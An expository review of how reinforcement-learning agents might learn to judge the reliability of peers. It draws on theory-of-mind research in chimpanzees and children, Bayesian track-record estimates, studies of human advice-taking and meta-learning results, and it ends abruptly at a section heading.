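# Theory of mind and judging the reliability of peers in reinforcement-learning agents

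## Learning agents that have to deal with other agents

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by scoring what it does, so that it gradually comes to favour actions that raise the score. Often the agent shares its task with other agents, its peers, and has to judge how much weight to give to what they do. For example, an agent might face two closed boxes, one of which holds food, and see a peer walking towards the box on the left. The peer may have watched someone put the food there. It may have seen that but then left the room and missed someone moving the food to the other box. It may also be bad at the task, or gain something by misleading the agent. The agent can't tell which explanation is right just from seeing the peer walk left.

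Suppose the agent spends ten rounds with one peer and then meets a new one. Both boxes open at the end of each round, showing the agent where the food was. Half of the peers walk to the food nine times in ten, and the other half only one time in ten. An agent that follows every peer finds food in half of the rounds (½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.5), as does an agent that always takes the other box or one that ignores peers and guesses. An agent that follows the peer only if it was correct in the previous round, and otherwise takes the other box, has a success rate of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 after the first round. An agent that has kept count of all nine earlier rounds and goes by the majority reaches almost exactly 0.90 in the tenth, which is the best it could do even if it had known the peer's type from the start.

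That running count is a very simple reliability belief, meaning an internal estimate of how far the agent can rely on one particular peer. The agent builds this estimate from evidence about that peer and uses it to choose actions. An agent that keeps such a count earns more reward than one that does not, so training could produce it without anyone programming it in. Whether training does produce it depends on how these agents learn and what they can remember.

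### Learning from reward

A reinforcement-learning task proceeds in time steps. At each step the agent receives an observation, which is what it can currently sense, and takes an action. The reward is a single number, and in many tasks it is zero at most steps (in the box task it might be 1 when the agent finds the food and 0 otherwise). The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into actions. An episode is one run of the task, for instance ten rounds with the same peer. The world then resets, and usually the agent does too.

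Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the aim as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Later rewards usually count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a reward of 1 is worth 0.99^15, or 0.86, after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. This difference matters for social behaviour because watching a peer takes time. An agent that waits two extra steps to see where the peer goes has to improve its chance of finding food by about two per cent for the wait to be worthwhile.

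In most current work the policy is a neural network whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. The agent plays many episodes, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more probable. The agent gets no labelled examples of correct actions, and the reward has no term for understanding the peer. If one agent finds the food by judging its peer well, and another finds it just as often through some accidental regularity in the training episodes, both receive the same score and the algorithm does not favour either.

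### Why the agent needs memory

In a partially observable task, unlike in chess, the current observation leaves out something the agent needs. Murphy gives the example of a maze in which the same view of a door could come from many different places, each requiring a different move. A peer's reliability is similarly hidden. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, built such a task from a cooking game. Each episode brings a partner with its own speeds for preparing ingredients and serving soup, which the agent can't observe directly and has to infer from what the partner does. For comparison, they also trained a network with no memory, which has to treat fast and slow partners alike whenever the kitchen looks the same.

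In principle, the ideal solution is for an agent that knows exactly how its world works to keep a probability for every possible state of that world, including every possible kind of peer, and update these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each observation. Murphy calls computing them, and the best policy based on them, wildly intractable. A substitute that needs less computation is to give the agent its last few observations together, but the agent then loses evidence about a peer once that evidence is older than the window. The agent in the box task that remembered a single round had this problem, and stayed at 0.82 however long it knew the peer.

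A recurrent neural network is the usual compromise. It carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from one time step to the next. At each step it combines the old hidden state with the new observation to make a new hidden state, h(t) = f(h(t−1), o(t)), which it uses to choose an action. The designer doesn't assign meanings to the numbers. In the box task, one of them could rise whenever the peer was correct and fall whenever it was wrong, which would replace the count, but training might instead spread the same information over the whole list or fail to store it.

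*Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) added a recurrent layer to a game-playing network that had previously relied on a stack of recent frames. The new network received only one frame at a time, but it matched the old one's scores on standard Atari games and also handled versions in which the screen flickered. Recurrence gave no systematic advantage over stacked frames while the network was learning to play, though the recurrent network adapted better when the quality of its observations changed afterwards.

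Such an agent changes on two timescales. Over many thousands of episodes, the training algorithm alters the weights, which is how the agent could acquire the general habit of keeping track of peers. Within one episode, the weights can stay fixed while the hidden state changes, which is how the agent could learn that its current peer is unreliable. Any belief about a particular peer's reliability is stored in the hidden state. Murphy cautions that recurrent policies typically do not plan actions to gather information, because they do not explicitly represent uncertainty, although such behaviour can arise when training covers many varied tasks. An agent may therefore learn from a peer's mistakes when it happens to see them but never deliberately test the peer.

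### Theory of mind

When an adviser gives a bad tip, people may suppose that the adviser was guessing, had outdated information, or was lying, and what they expect from the adviser next time depends on which explanation they settle on. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether chimpanzees have it. By their definition, an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called it a theory because no one can observe such states directly, and because the attributions can be used to predict behaviour.

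Premack and Woodruff tested Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched short videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get bananas that were out of reach, for example hanging from the ceiling. The trainer froze the tape before the man succeeded, gave her two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room. She picked the solution in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on one problem, in which the man had to unload heavy blocks from a box. Premack and Woodruff thought that she saw the man as wanting the bananas and knowing how to get them. They ruled out that she was matching objects in the photograph to objects on the screen, since every scene contained the same objects. They conceded that this experiment could not rule out that she had met similar sequences in her own life and chose the picture that completed them.

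The same paper describes an experiment much like the box task. One of two containers held food, and a trainer who knew which one pointed the chimpanzee to a container. A kind trainer always pointed to the food, and a selfish trainer, who wore a very different costume, always pointed to the empty container. Of four young chimpanzees tested over nearly two years, two learned to discount the selfish trainer's pointing. This behavior could reflect distrust, but it could also come from learning to go where one costume points and away from where the other points, with no idea that the trainers knew or intended anything.

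Premack and Woodruff designed a version of the experiment with 100 containers and two bad advisers. A liar in a red hat is present when the food goes in and always directs the animal to a wrong container. A well-meaning fool in a green hat is at the back of the animal's room at the time, sees nothing, and guesses. The fool is right about one time in a hundred and the liar never is, so an agent that only tracked their accuracy would rate them almost equally. An agent with a theory of mind could also predict that if both advisers watched the food go in, the fool would become worth following and the liar would not. Premack and Woodruff hoped the animal would dislike the liar and tolerate the fool, but they were still running the experiment when they published and had no result to report.

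Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, reviewed twenty years of experiments and found no substantial progress in determining whether apes have concepts such as "want" and "know". Experimenters then turned to other designs, including competition over food.

### The Sally–Anne test

Research on children moved faster, largely because it had a good test. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith adapted the test from a puppet play by Wimmer and Perner in *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (1985). The experimenter introduces two dolls, Sally and Anne, and checks that the child can tell them apart. Sally hides a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it.

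The correct answer is the basket. Sally now has a false belief about where the marble is because she didn't see Anne move it. The child knows that the marble is in the box and has to set this knowledge aside to predict what Sally will do. If Anne hadn't moved the marble, a child could have answered correctly just by saying where it was, without thinking about Sally. In the 1985 experiment, 23 of 27 typically developing children and 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome gave the correct answer, but only 4 of 20 autistic children did. Psychologists have since become less sure that a missing theory of mind explains autism, but the test became the standard one.

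A child may also answer wrongly for other reasons, such as finding the story hard to follow. According to The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind*, Debbie Zaitchik introduced a suitable control in 1990. Sally puts a ball in the basket and takes a Polaroid photograph, Anne moves the ball to the box, and the child has to predict where the ball will be in the picture. This task demands about as much memory and attention but requires no reasoning about beliefs, so a child who fails the question about Sally's belief and passes the one about the photograph probably has trouble with beliefs in particular.

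Correct answers are also open to doubt. A child or a program could choose the basket every time by applying the rule "people look for a thing where they last put it", without representing Sally's belief. This is a greater worry for a learning agent, because a child hears the story once or twice, whereas an agent may meet thousands of episodes with the same structure and be rewarded for every shortcut that works.

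### Three questions about reward-trained agents

Researchers call an ability emergent if it arises from training on task reward alone, with no part of the network and no training signal devoted to peers. Others have built the ability in, as in ToMnet, a network trained expressly to model other agents. Whether an agent trained only by task reward learns to act on a reliability belief may well depend on the peers it trains with. If three quarters of the peers in the box task were good, following everybody would already succeed in 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 of the rounds. Telling the peers apart could then add at most 0.20, compared with 0.40 before, so the training pressure to learn to do so would be correspondingly weaker.

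Following peers requires no memory and increases reward immediately if most of them are good. Keeping track of a peer increases reward only after the network has learned to store that peer's record and use it. An agent could therefore plausibly follow everyone for a long time before it learns to judge peers, or never learn to judge them.

If good peers always wear one costume and bad peers another, an agent that has learned to trust peers by their costume behaves identically to one that has learned to trust them by their track record. To tell which rule an agent has learned, the experimenter has to find a case where the two rules call for different actions, as the Sally-Anne test does when Anne moves the marble, or look inside the network for a belief about the peer's reliability and check that it affects what the agent does.

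These questions matter in practice when one agent's success depends on another's work. Mon-Williams and colleagues consider artificial agents that will share people's homes and workplaces, and compare the problem to a group project among students who have never met, who must find out who can write code and who can give the talk to divide the work well. Premack and Woodruff noted that people accept or reject information according to whether they think the informant knows, guesses or deceives. An agent that uses a simpler rule can look just as discerning until conditions change. In the box task, an agent that follows the costume of the good peers and avoids the boxes chosen by the others finds the food nine times in ten. When the costumes are swapped, it finds the food one time in ten, and any agent that has learned to follow it goes to the same wrong boxes.

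## What it means for a peer to be reliable

A peer's reliability is the probability, q, that its action or report is right for the task. In the box task, this is the probability that the peer walks to the box with the food, so a peer that guesses has a q of 0.5. A peer's q depends on the situation, so the same peer may have a high q when it has watched someone hide the food and a low one when it has been out of the room.

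To be right by more than luck, a peer must have seen what it needs to know (informedness), be able to turn that into the right action (competence), and not be trying to mislead anyone (honesty). Three example peers each lack one of these. A clumsy peer sees which of two boxes the food goes into, but confuses the boxes half of the time. An absent peer would never confuse them, but it is always outside when the food goes in, so it has to guess. A lying peer knows where the food is, but walks to the empty box in a random half of the rounds to mislead the agent. All three have a q of 0.5, so an agent that only counts right and wrong choices would rate them the same.

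Their reliability diverges when conditions change. If someone puts a window in the wall, the absent peer can watch the food go in and its q rises to 1, while the clumsy peer and the lying peer stay at 0.5. Painting the boxes different colours would help only the clumsy peer, and giving each peer a share of whatever the agent finds would change only the liar. An agent that knew why each peer failed could predict these changes, whereas an agent that counts would have to watch more rounds. Children appear to use all three kinds of evidence. *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals* summarises experiments in which two informants contradict each other and children put more trust in the one who has been accurate before, has better access to the information, or is more benevolent.

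### Peers that are usually wrong

With two boxes, a peer that is wrong nine times in ten is as useful as one that is right nine times in ten, provided the agent knows which it faces, because the agent can open the box that the wrong peer didn't choose. If the peer is right with probability q, its choice removes 1 − H(q) of the one bit of uncertainty about where the food is, where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q). This is 0.53 bits when q is 0.9 or 0.1, and zero when q is 0.5 and the peer is only guessing. A peer is therefore more informative the further q is from 0.5, in either direction.

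The symmetry holds only when there are two options. With Premack and Woodruff's 100 containers, a liar that always points to a wrong container rules out only that one, which improves the agent's chances from 1 in 100 to 1 in 99.

People can learn to use a source that is usually wrong, but they need good feedback. In *Mechanisms of mistrust*, Schulz, Streicher and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two policies was better for an imaginary planet. Before each choice, participants saw the verdicts of a news station's five experts. The experts at a helpful station were each right 75 per cent of the time, those at a random station 50 per cent, and those at an "opposite" station 25 per cent. One group of 123 people saw the true answer after every round. They started at chance with the opposite station, but within 28 rounds they had learned to invert its verdicts and were almost as accurate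 as with the helpful one.

Another 111 people saw only the verdicts of a second panel, whose experts were each right 75 per cent of the time. At first they believed the opposite station and scored below chance, and by the end of the 28 rounds they were mostly ignoring it. An ideal Bayesian learner did nearly as well with this noisy feedback as with the true answers, so the feedback was informative enough to learn from. Participants may have struggled partly because they expected sources to be helpful. The models that Schulz and colleagues fitted to their choices started from an expected accuracy of 0.60 in the first group and 0.68 in the second. Participants also rated the opposite station lowest for trust, but higher for improving their decisions. The agent therefore needs more than "trust" in the everyday sense. It needs an estimate of q that it can use both to follow sources that are usually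 right and to reverse the advice of those that are usually wrong.

An expert's average accuracy is sometimes not enough to judge its advice. The experiment included a biased station, whose experts endorsed blue 90 per cent of the time when blue was better, but endorsed green only 50 per cent of the time when green was better. Each expert was right 70 per cent of the time on average. Suppose three of the five endorse blue. An agent that knew only the average would give blue a 0.70 probability of being better, but an agent that knew about the bias would compute the odds for blue as (0.9/0.5)³ × (0.1/0.5)² = 0.23, and so give green a 0.81 probability of being better. Participants who saw the true answers were roughly undecided in this case, and those with noisy feedback showed no reliable sign of having noticed the bias.

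### Estimating reliability from a track record

Now give the agent in the box task some evidence of its own, such as a faint smell of food, that points to the right box with probability p = 0.7. It has just met a peer and considers every value of q between 0 and 1 equally likely. After it has seen the peer make s right and f wrong choices, Bayes' rule gives each value of q a weight proportional to q^s (1 − q)^f. This is a Beta distribution, and its mean is

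estimate of q = (1 + s) / (2 + s + f).

Suppose the smell points left, the peer goes right, and their errors are independent. Either the smell is right and the peer wrong, with probability p(1 − q), or the smell is wrong and the peer right, with probability (1 − p)q. The agent should follow the peer if the second probability is larger, which simplifies to q > p. Both expressions are linear in q, so an agent that is unsure of q can use its mean estimate and ignore the rest of the distribution. It should follow the peer only when that estimate exceeds 0.7.

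| Peer's record | Estimate of q | What to follow when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | Own signal |
| 1 right | 0.67 | Own signal |
| 2 right | 0.75 | Peer |
| 2 right, 1 wrong | 0.60 | Own signal |
| 3 right, 1 wrong | 0.67 | Own signal |
| 4 right, 1 wrong | 0.71 | Peer |

One error after two right choices undoes the peer's advantage, and the peer needs two more right choices to regain it. In general, the agent should follow the peer when s > (4 + 7f)/3, where s is the number of right choices and f the number of errors, so it takes more than two right choices to offset each error.

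The rule also applies in reverse to peers that are usually wrong. After two wrong choices and no right ones, the estimate is 0.25, so the agent should switch boxes whenever the peer agrees with it. If the estimate is between 0.3 and 0.7, the peer never changes what the agent does. A peer that is right 60 per cent of the time provides some information, but on its own it can't improve the choices of an agent whose signal is better. Three such peers would outweigh the signal if their errors were independent and they all contradicted it (odds of 1.5³ = 3.4 against 0.7/0.3 = 2.3).

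How quickly the agent should trust a peer also depends on the peers it expects to meet. In the original box task, half of the peers were right 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. An agent that knew this would raise its estimate of the probability that a peer's next choice is right from 0.50 to 0.82 after a single right choice, and should follow the peer immediately. An experimenter who sees an agent defer after one success therefore can't conclude that the agent is gullible without knowing which peers it trained with.

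The formula also gives an old choice the same weight as a recent one, which is a mistake if the peer can change. A common alternative moves the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new outcome, such as a tenth. Starting from 0.5, a peer then needs five right choices in a row to pass 0.7, but its old choices gradually lose their influence. This is especially relevant with dishonest advisers, who may change their behaviour when it benefits them. In *Inferring on the Intentions of Others by Hierarchical Bayesian Learning* (2014), players gave more weight to advice from consistently helpful advisers. When advisers switched strategy to increase their own winnings, players' beliefs about the advice depended more on how changeable they thought the adviser was. Some designers give their agents an explicit peer model to deal with deceptive peers.

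### How people use a track record

The counting rule describes people fairly well. In *The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise*, Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues (2013) had 25 people bet for or against forecasters who predicted whether an asset's price would rise or fall. Each forecaster was right between 30 and 70 per cent of the time. Participants won a dollar for a correct bet, whether for or against the forecaster, so a forecaster who was right 30 per cent of the time was as valuable to them as one who was right 70 per cent.

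The model that best matched participants' bets used the Beta formula but updated twice in each round. The first update depended on whether the forecast agreed with the participant's own view of the asset, and the second on whether it was correct. Only the outcome should have counted, because each forecaster had a fixed chance of being right whatever the asset did. Participants may not have realised this, and Boorman and colleagues suggest that participants imagined the forecasters tracking the asset much as they did. Participants gave human forecasters substantial credit for correct forecasts they had agreed with, but hardly any for those they had disagreed with. For forecasters described as algorithms, agreement made little difference to the credit for a correct forecast.

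An agent can judge an adviser accurately and still use the advice poorly. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) paired 89 participants with seven artificial advisers who differed in accuracy and in how well their confidence matched their accuracy. Participants adjusted to the different advisers but gave too much weight to their own judgments, even when the experimenters told them both their own characteristics and the adviser's. They lost the most with the better advisers. So if a learning agent uses a peer's advice poorly, that is only weak evidence that it has no belief about the peer's reliability.

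### When the agent doesn't find out who was right

All of these estimates need some way to check the peer. Bernard, Depierreux and Mascaro (2026), in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, point out that judging accuracy requires both a track record and independent knowledge of the truth, and that someone who meets a new informant in an unfamiliar field has neither. In their experiment with 225 children aged 4 to 11, even four-year-olds preferred a speaker who made informative claims of unknown accuracy ("a dibleur is a bird") to one who stated empty truths ("a dibleur is a dibleur"). The children changed their preference when the informative speaker was clearly wrong.

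Reward can sometimes provide the check. With two boxes, the agent's reward shows whether the peer was right, whichever box the agent opened. With 100 boxes, an agent that ignores its peer and finds nothing still doesn't know whether the peer was right, so it may have to follow a peer to learn whether that peer is reliable.

Early work on advice between learning agents avoided the problem of judging which peers are reliable by making each agent's score public. In the early 2000s, Nunes and Oliveira's *On Learning by Exchanging Advice* simulated agents that each controlled the traffic lights at a separate crossing, using different learning algorithms. An agent could describe its situation to a peer with a better score, ask what the peer would do, and train itself towards the answer. Initial results suggested that this sped up learning, although bad advice and blind reliance could disrupt it.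 The paper built on work from the 1990s, notably by Tan, who found in 1993 that agents learned faster when they shared experiences or policies, and did best with experiences from an expert. However, a public score measures only competence, so an agent that relies on it has no protection against a skilled peer that is uninformed or dishonest.

Without scores or feedback, the agent can still compare the peer's choices with its own. If their errors are independent, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

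A = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

For p = 0.7, A is 0.66 for a peer with q = 0.9, 0.50 for a guesser, and 0.34 for a peer with q = 0.1. An agent that is right more often than not can therefore rank its peers correctly without seeing inside a box. If it also knows its own accuracy, it can recover q by rearranging the formula as q = (A − (1 − p))/(2p − 1). For the first peer, this gives (0.66 − 0.30)/0.40 = 0.9.

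Agreement is a much weaker signal than feedback, though. Over 20 rounds with feedback, the agent would see the good peer succeed about 18 times and the guesser about 10 times. Without feedback, it would agree with the good peer about 13 times and with the guesser about 10 times, and luck typically shifts these counts by two. At p = 0.5, the agent agrees with every peer half the time and learns nothing about any of them. This is especially a problem for an agent still learning its task, because its own judgment is then at its worst.

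Mirzaei, Shariatpanahi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Expertise of Non-Expert and Diverse Agents in Social Bandit Learning*, studied a learner that could see its peers' choices but not their rewards. It judged peers partly by how far their choices diverged from what its own experience favoured. Because that comparison is inaccurate early on, it also used the entropy of each peer's choices, meaning how evenly the peer spread them over the options. The learner picked out useful peers from among random and mediocre ones, and benefited even when none of its peers was an expert.

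Another problem arises if the agent uses the agreement rate as its estimate of q. Even a perfect peer agrees with the agent in only 70 per cent of rounds, so in the long run the estimate never exceeds the 0.7 it requires before deferring. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, note that an agent using agreement in this way can never discover that an adviser is better than the agent itself.

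Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people get around this by using their own confidence. Suppose the smell of food is strong in half of the rounds, when the agent is right 90 per cent of the time, and weak in the other half, when it is guessing. Its overall accuracy is still 70 per cent. When the smell is strong, the agent agrees with the good peer in 82 per cent of rounds and with the guesser in 50 per cent. When the smell is weak, it agrees with each peer in 50 per cent of rounds. Ignoring the weak rounds doubles the difference in agreement between the two peers, from 16 to 32 percentage points. Pescetelli and Yeung's model gives less weight to rounds in which the agent is less confident, rather than ignoring them. If the agent is 80 per cent sure of its choice, a peer that agrees gets 0.8 of a success and a peer that disagrees gets 0.2.

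### Agreement between peers that make the same mistakes

The agreement formula fails when errors are not independent. In the extreme case, a peer that copies the agent always agrees with it, but is right only 70 per cent of the time and adds no information. More generally, if c is the covariance between the agent being right and the peer being right, agreement with two options is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) + 2c. An agent that only counts agreements can't separate a peer's accuracy from errors it shares with that peer.

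Pescetelli and Yeung tested people in both situations. Participants decided which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots, then heard an adviser's opinion. The difficulty was set so that participants were right about 70 per cent of the time. In the first experiment, the advisers' errors were independent of the participants'. Advisers who were right 80 per cent of the time influenced participants more than those who were right 60 per cent of the time, even among the 23 participants who never learned the correct answers.

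The second experiment separated accuracy from agreement. In ten typical rounds, a participant was right seven times and wrong three times. One adviser agreed with an average of 5.5 of the right answers and 0.5 of the wrong ones, so she was 80 per cent accurate but agreed only 60 per cent of the time. Another agreed with an average of 5.5 of the right answers and 2.5 of the wrong ones, so she was 60 per cent accurate but agreed 80 per cent of the time. Participants who received no feedback rated advisers as trustworthy if they agreed often, and accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings. Accuracy slightly affected how far the advice moved them, which fits the idea that they were also using their own confidence. Participants who received feedback trusted accurate advisers more, but they too favoured those who agreed with them.

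An agent's confidence does not help it judge a peer that shares the errors the agent is confident about. In a third experiment, all the advisers were equally accurate and agreed with the participant equally often overall, but one agreed more often when the participant was confident and another when the participant was unsure. Without feedback, participants gave the highest trust ratings to the adviser who agreed more often when they were confident, although the difference between these two advisers was not statistically significant. With feedback, they rated the adviser who agreed more often when they were unsure above the other.

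Pescetelli and Yeung then simulated populations of agents. Each agent repeatedly judged from noisy evidence whether an event was of type A or type B, and consulted another agent. It then moved its trust in that agent a tenth of the way towards 1 if the other had been right, or towards 0 if it had been wrong. When it got no feedback, it used agreement or confidence-weighted agreement instead. In populations without shared biases, agents came to trust accurate peers more even when no agent received feedback, though agents with very noisy evidence could hardly tell good peers from bad.

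The result changed when half of the agents started out biased towards A and the other half towards B. The two groups were equally accurate, and with constant feedback agents trusted both equally. When feedback was rare and the evidence weak, they came to trust members of their own group more. In some of the runs, the agents also began to revise their biases from experience halfway through. If they chose partners at random and took advice at face value, the biases faded even without feedback. If they chose partners they trusted, some bias could persist even with feedback in up to 80 per cent of rounds. With feedback in fewer than about 40 per cent of rounds, and little noise, the groups drifted to opposite extremes, one almost always expecting A and the other B.

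Every agent in these simulations estimated how reliable its peers were, and in some runs used the estimates to choose whom to consult. Without feedback, the estimates partly measured how similar the peers were to the agent. The same could happen among learning agents that share a training history, since they are likely to make similar mistakes. This also makes tests that define trust by agreement, such as the language-model benchmark KAIROS, harder to interpret.

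## Acting on a belief, and simpler rules that look the same

The agents in Pescetelli and Yeung's simulations estimated how reliable their peers were, though they misjudged some of them. An agent can also deal well with its peers without estimating anything about them, if a simpler rule earns the same reward. AI research has no standard criterion for telling the two cases apart. Cuzzolin (2026) says in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind* that researchers have built partial models of machine theory of mind without first defining the term. Cuzzolin's first principle is that an agent should keep updating its models of others from experience.

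A reliability belief is much narrower than a theory of mind, and three properties are enough to identify it. It is an estimate of one particular peer's reliability, it combines evidence over time, and it can guide decisions other than the one the agent learned it for.

The agent's estimate has to be about one particular peer. Suppose two peers take turns in the box task, and one is right 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent. An agent that keeps separate records soon finds the food in 90 per cent of rounds. An agent that follows if the last choice it saw was right, whoever made it, and otherwise takes the other box finds the food in only 18 per cent of rounds, because it judges each peer by what the other one just did. This flaw never shows if every training episode has a single peer, so an agent trained that way may only have learned to estimate whether following currently works.

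A belief should guide more than one kind of action, so the agent's other decisions matter too. Suppose the food is worth 1 and the agent can now give up 0.3 of reward to look inside a box before choosing. Looking is worthwhile if the agent's chance of choosing correctly without it is below 0.7. In the original task, with one peer per episode, the agent should look when it meets a new peer, since its chance is 0.5. After the peer makes one right choice, the agent's chance is 0.82 and it should not look. If the peer's next choice is wrong, the chance returns to 0.5 and looking is worthwhile again. An agent that remembers only the last outcome can't distinguish this peer from one that has been wrong five times in a row, which it could safely contradict without looking.

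It would be unfair to expect a network to use an option it has never had, so a better test first trains the agent on the new choice with a few kinds of record, then checks whether it chooses sensibly with records left out of that training.

### Four rules for judging one peer

The rule "follow the peer if it was right last time, otherwise do the opposite" scores 0.82 in the box task, and an ideal learner eventually scores 0.90. The ideal learner starts with even odds that the peer is reliable. A right choice is nine times as probable from a reliable peer as from an unreliable one (0.9 against 0.1), so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by nine. A wrong choice divides them by nine. After R right and W wrong choices, the odds are therefore

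9^(R − W) to 1.

After five right choices and then one wrong one, this gives odds of 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1. The ideal learner follows the peer and finds the food with probability almost exactly 0.90. An agent using the last-outcome rule picks the other box and finds the food about one time in ten.

Such a case is a dissociation test, in which two rules that mostly agree during training lead to different actions. Experimenters need to look for these cases deliberately, because in the long run the two rules lead to the same box in about 90 per cent of rounds, and only about 3 per cent of episodes begin with five right choices and one wrong one.

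Passing this test doesn't show that the agent keeps a full count, because simpler rules also pass it. One is a counter with four states. It moves up one state after a right choice and down one after a wrong choice, stops at either end, and makes the agent follow the peer in the top two states. In the long run it scores 0.89. Another is the running average described earlier, with a step size of 0.1. If the agent follows the peer whenever this average is above 0.5, it scores almost 0.90. These rules behave differently after longer runs of errors.

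| Peer's record | Last outcome | Four-state counter | Running average | Full tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 right, then 1 wrong | Opposite | Follow | Follow (0.63) | Follow (6,561 to 1) |
| 5 right, then 2 wrong | Opposite | Opposite | Follow (0.57) | Follow (729 to 1) |
| 5 right, then 4 wrong | Opposite | Opposite | Opposite (0.46) | Follow (9 to 1) |

The full tally is the best of these rules only if peers never change. If a peer can turn from reliable to unreliable, four errors in a row are a good reason to stop following it. The counter, the average and the tally all combine evidence over time, so any of them could be the basis of a belief about reliability, though the counter's would be cruder.

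An agent that uses the last-outcome rule earns almost as much reward as one that keeps a tally. Over an episode of ten rounds, an agent that follows everyone finds the food 5 times on average, one that uses the last-outcome rule 7.88 times, and one that keeps the tally 8.38 times. The last-outcome rule therefore achieves about 85 per cent of the possible improvement over following everyone. In episodes of three rounds, counting adds nothing, because the two rules can differ only when the peer has been right once and wrong once, and then both boxes are equally good.

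### Whether a tally counts as a belief

The Bayesian only has to remember one number in this task, R − W. It may seem odd to call this number a belief about somebody.

One argument for doing so is that the tally contains all the evidence about reliability in the peer's record. Anyone who knows the tally and the mix of peers can work out the odds that the peer is reliable, without knowing the order of the outcomes. The tally can also be wrong, as a belief can. One reliable peer in a hundred is wrong in both of its first two rounds, and the agent then treats it as unreliable until more evidence corrects the error.

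Such a modest use of mental terms has a precedent. *Animal mindreading* (Heyes, 2015) discusses a proposal by Butterfill and Apperly that an animal can track what others believe without representing beliefs as such. They compare this to an animal that avoids rotten smells, which benefits because the smells go with toxicity, even though it doesn't know what a toxicologist knows. In their account, an animal could keep track of where another last encountered an object and expect that animal to act as if the object were still there. This record can be correct or incorrect, and it guides the animal's actions, but it involves no concept of belief.

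The main objection is that the tally isn't specific to a peer with a mind. The agent could keep the same tally for a lamp that lit up over one of the boxes. The tally also doesn't distinguish a peer that can't see from one that is lying, so the agent can't use it to predict what would happen if someone put a window in the wall. Even as a measure of reliability, the tally is incomplete, because its meaning depends on what the network has learned about the mix of peers. If the two kinds of peer were right 60 and 40 per cent of the time, a tally of +4 would mean odds of about 5 to 1 instead of 6,561 to 1.

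This last point seems to be a reason to look at the whole network, since no single number in any system has meaning by itself. The lamp is a more serious objection, but to the claim that the agent has a theory of mind. An agent that tracks lamps and peers in the same way hasn't shown that it has one, but it may still have a good estimate of how far it can rely on each. A tally therefore counts as a reliability belief if the agent keeps one for each peer and can use it in several decisions, but not if it can only switch the agent between following and opposing whoever is present.

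### Why training might produce an estimate

Researchers who expect such estimates to emerge from reward can give an argument with four premises:

1. The best action depends on a hidden trait of the peer.
2. Training covers many peers that differ in this trait.
3. The agent has memory.
4. Optimisation succeeds, so that the agent acts as well as its information allows.

The conclusion is that the agent's memory must carry whatever it needs to estimate the trait.

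In the box task, an agent should follow the peer now whether the tally is +1 or +4. After two more errors by the peer, these tallies become −1 and +2, so the agent should choose different boxes in the two cases. An agent whose memory stored both tallies the same way would choose badly in one case, so a perfect agent has to keep them distinct while enough rounds remain for the difference to matter. In the last round, it only needs to know whether the tally is positive.

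Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain how training can lead to this result although nobody tells the network about Bayes' rule or the hidden trait. Suppose the network trains on a million episodes of the box task. The peer's first choice is right in 500,000 of them, of which 450,000 involve a reliable peer and 50,000 an unreliable one. The second choice is also right in 410,000 of those 500,000 episodes (450,000 × 0.9 + 50,000 × 0.1), or 82 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the same probability, so a network that fits the frequencies in its training data behaves as if it had made the inference. Ortega and colleagues call this kind of training memory-based meta-learning, because slow changes to the weights produce a network that learns quickly through its memory.

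Ortega and colleagues illustrated the idea by training a small recurrent network to predict tosses of coins with unknown biases. The ideal predictor counts heads and tails and applies the previous section's formula for estimating q from a peer's right and wrong choices. Plotted in two dimensions, the network's memory states formed a lattice very similar to that of the ideal counter, in which heads then tails leads to the same point as tails then heads.

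*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) reports a later, larger test on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, in which the agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. The box task is close to a bandit task whose options are "follow" and "do the opposite". In the study, each episode lasted 20 steps, and the tasks were simple enough that the researchers could compute the best possible behaviour. They trained ten networks on each task, and the networks' behaviour became almost indistinguishable from this optimum.

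Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal workings of the two kinds of agent by learning a translation from the memory states of one to those of the other, then checking whether the translated states still produced the right outputs. Translating from network to ideal agent worked well, but translating in the other direction did not always work. They suggest this is because the networks store more than they need. The ideal agent is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, while a network may be in different states.

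An agent's memory can hold the information needed to estimate a peer's reliability without holding the estimate itself. Over nine rounds, a peer can produce 512 different records but only ten different tallies, and a network could in principle store the whole record and learn a response to each one. In the bandit tasks, even untrained networks had memory states that translated well into those of the ideal agent, probably because a large random network maps almost every history to a different state. Reading a peer's record out of an agent's hidden state therefore does not show that the agent uses it.

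#### How far the premises hold

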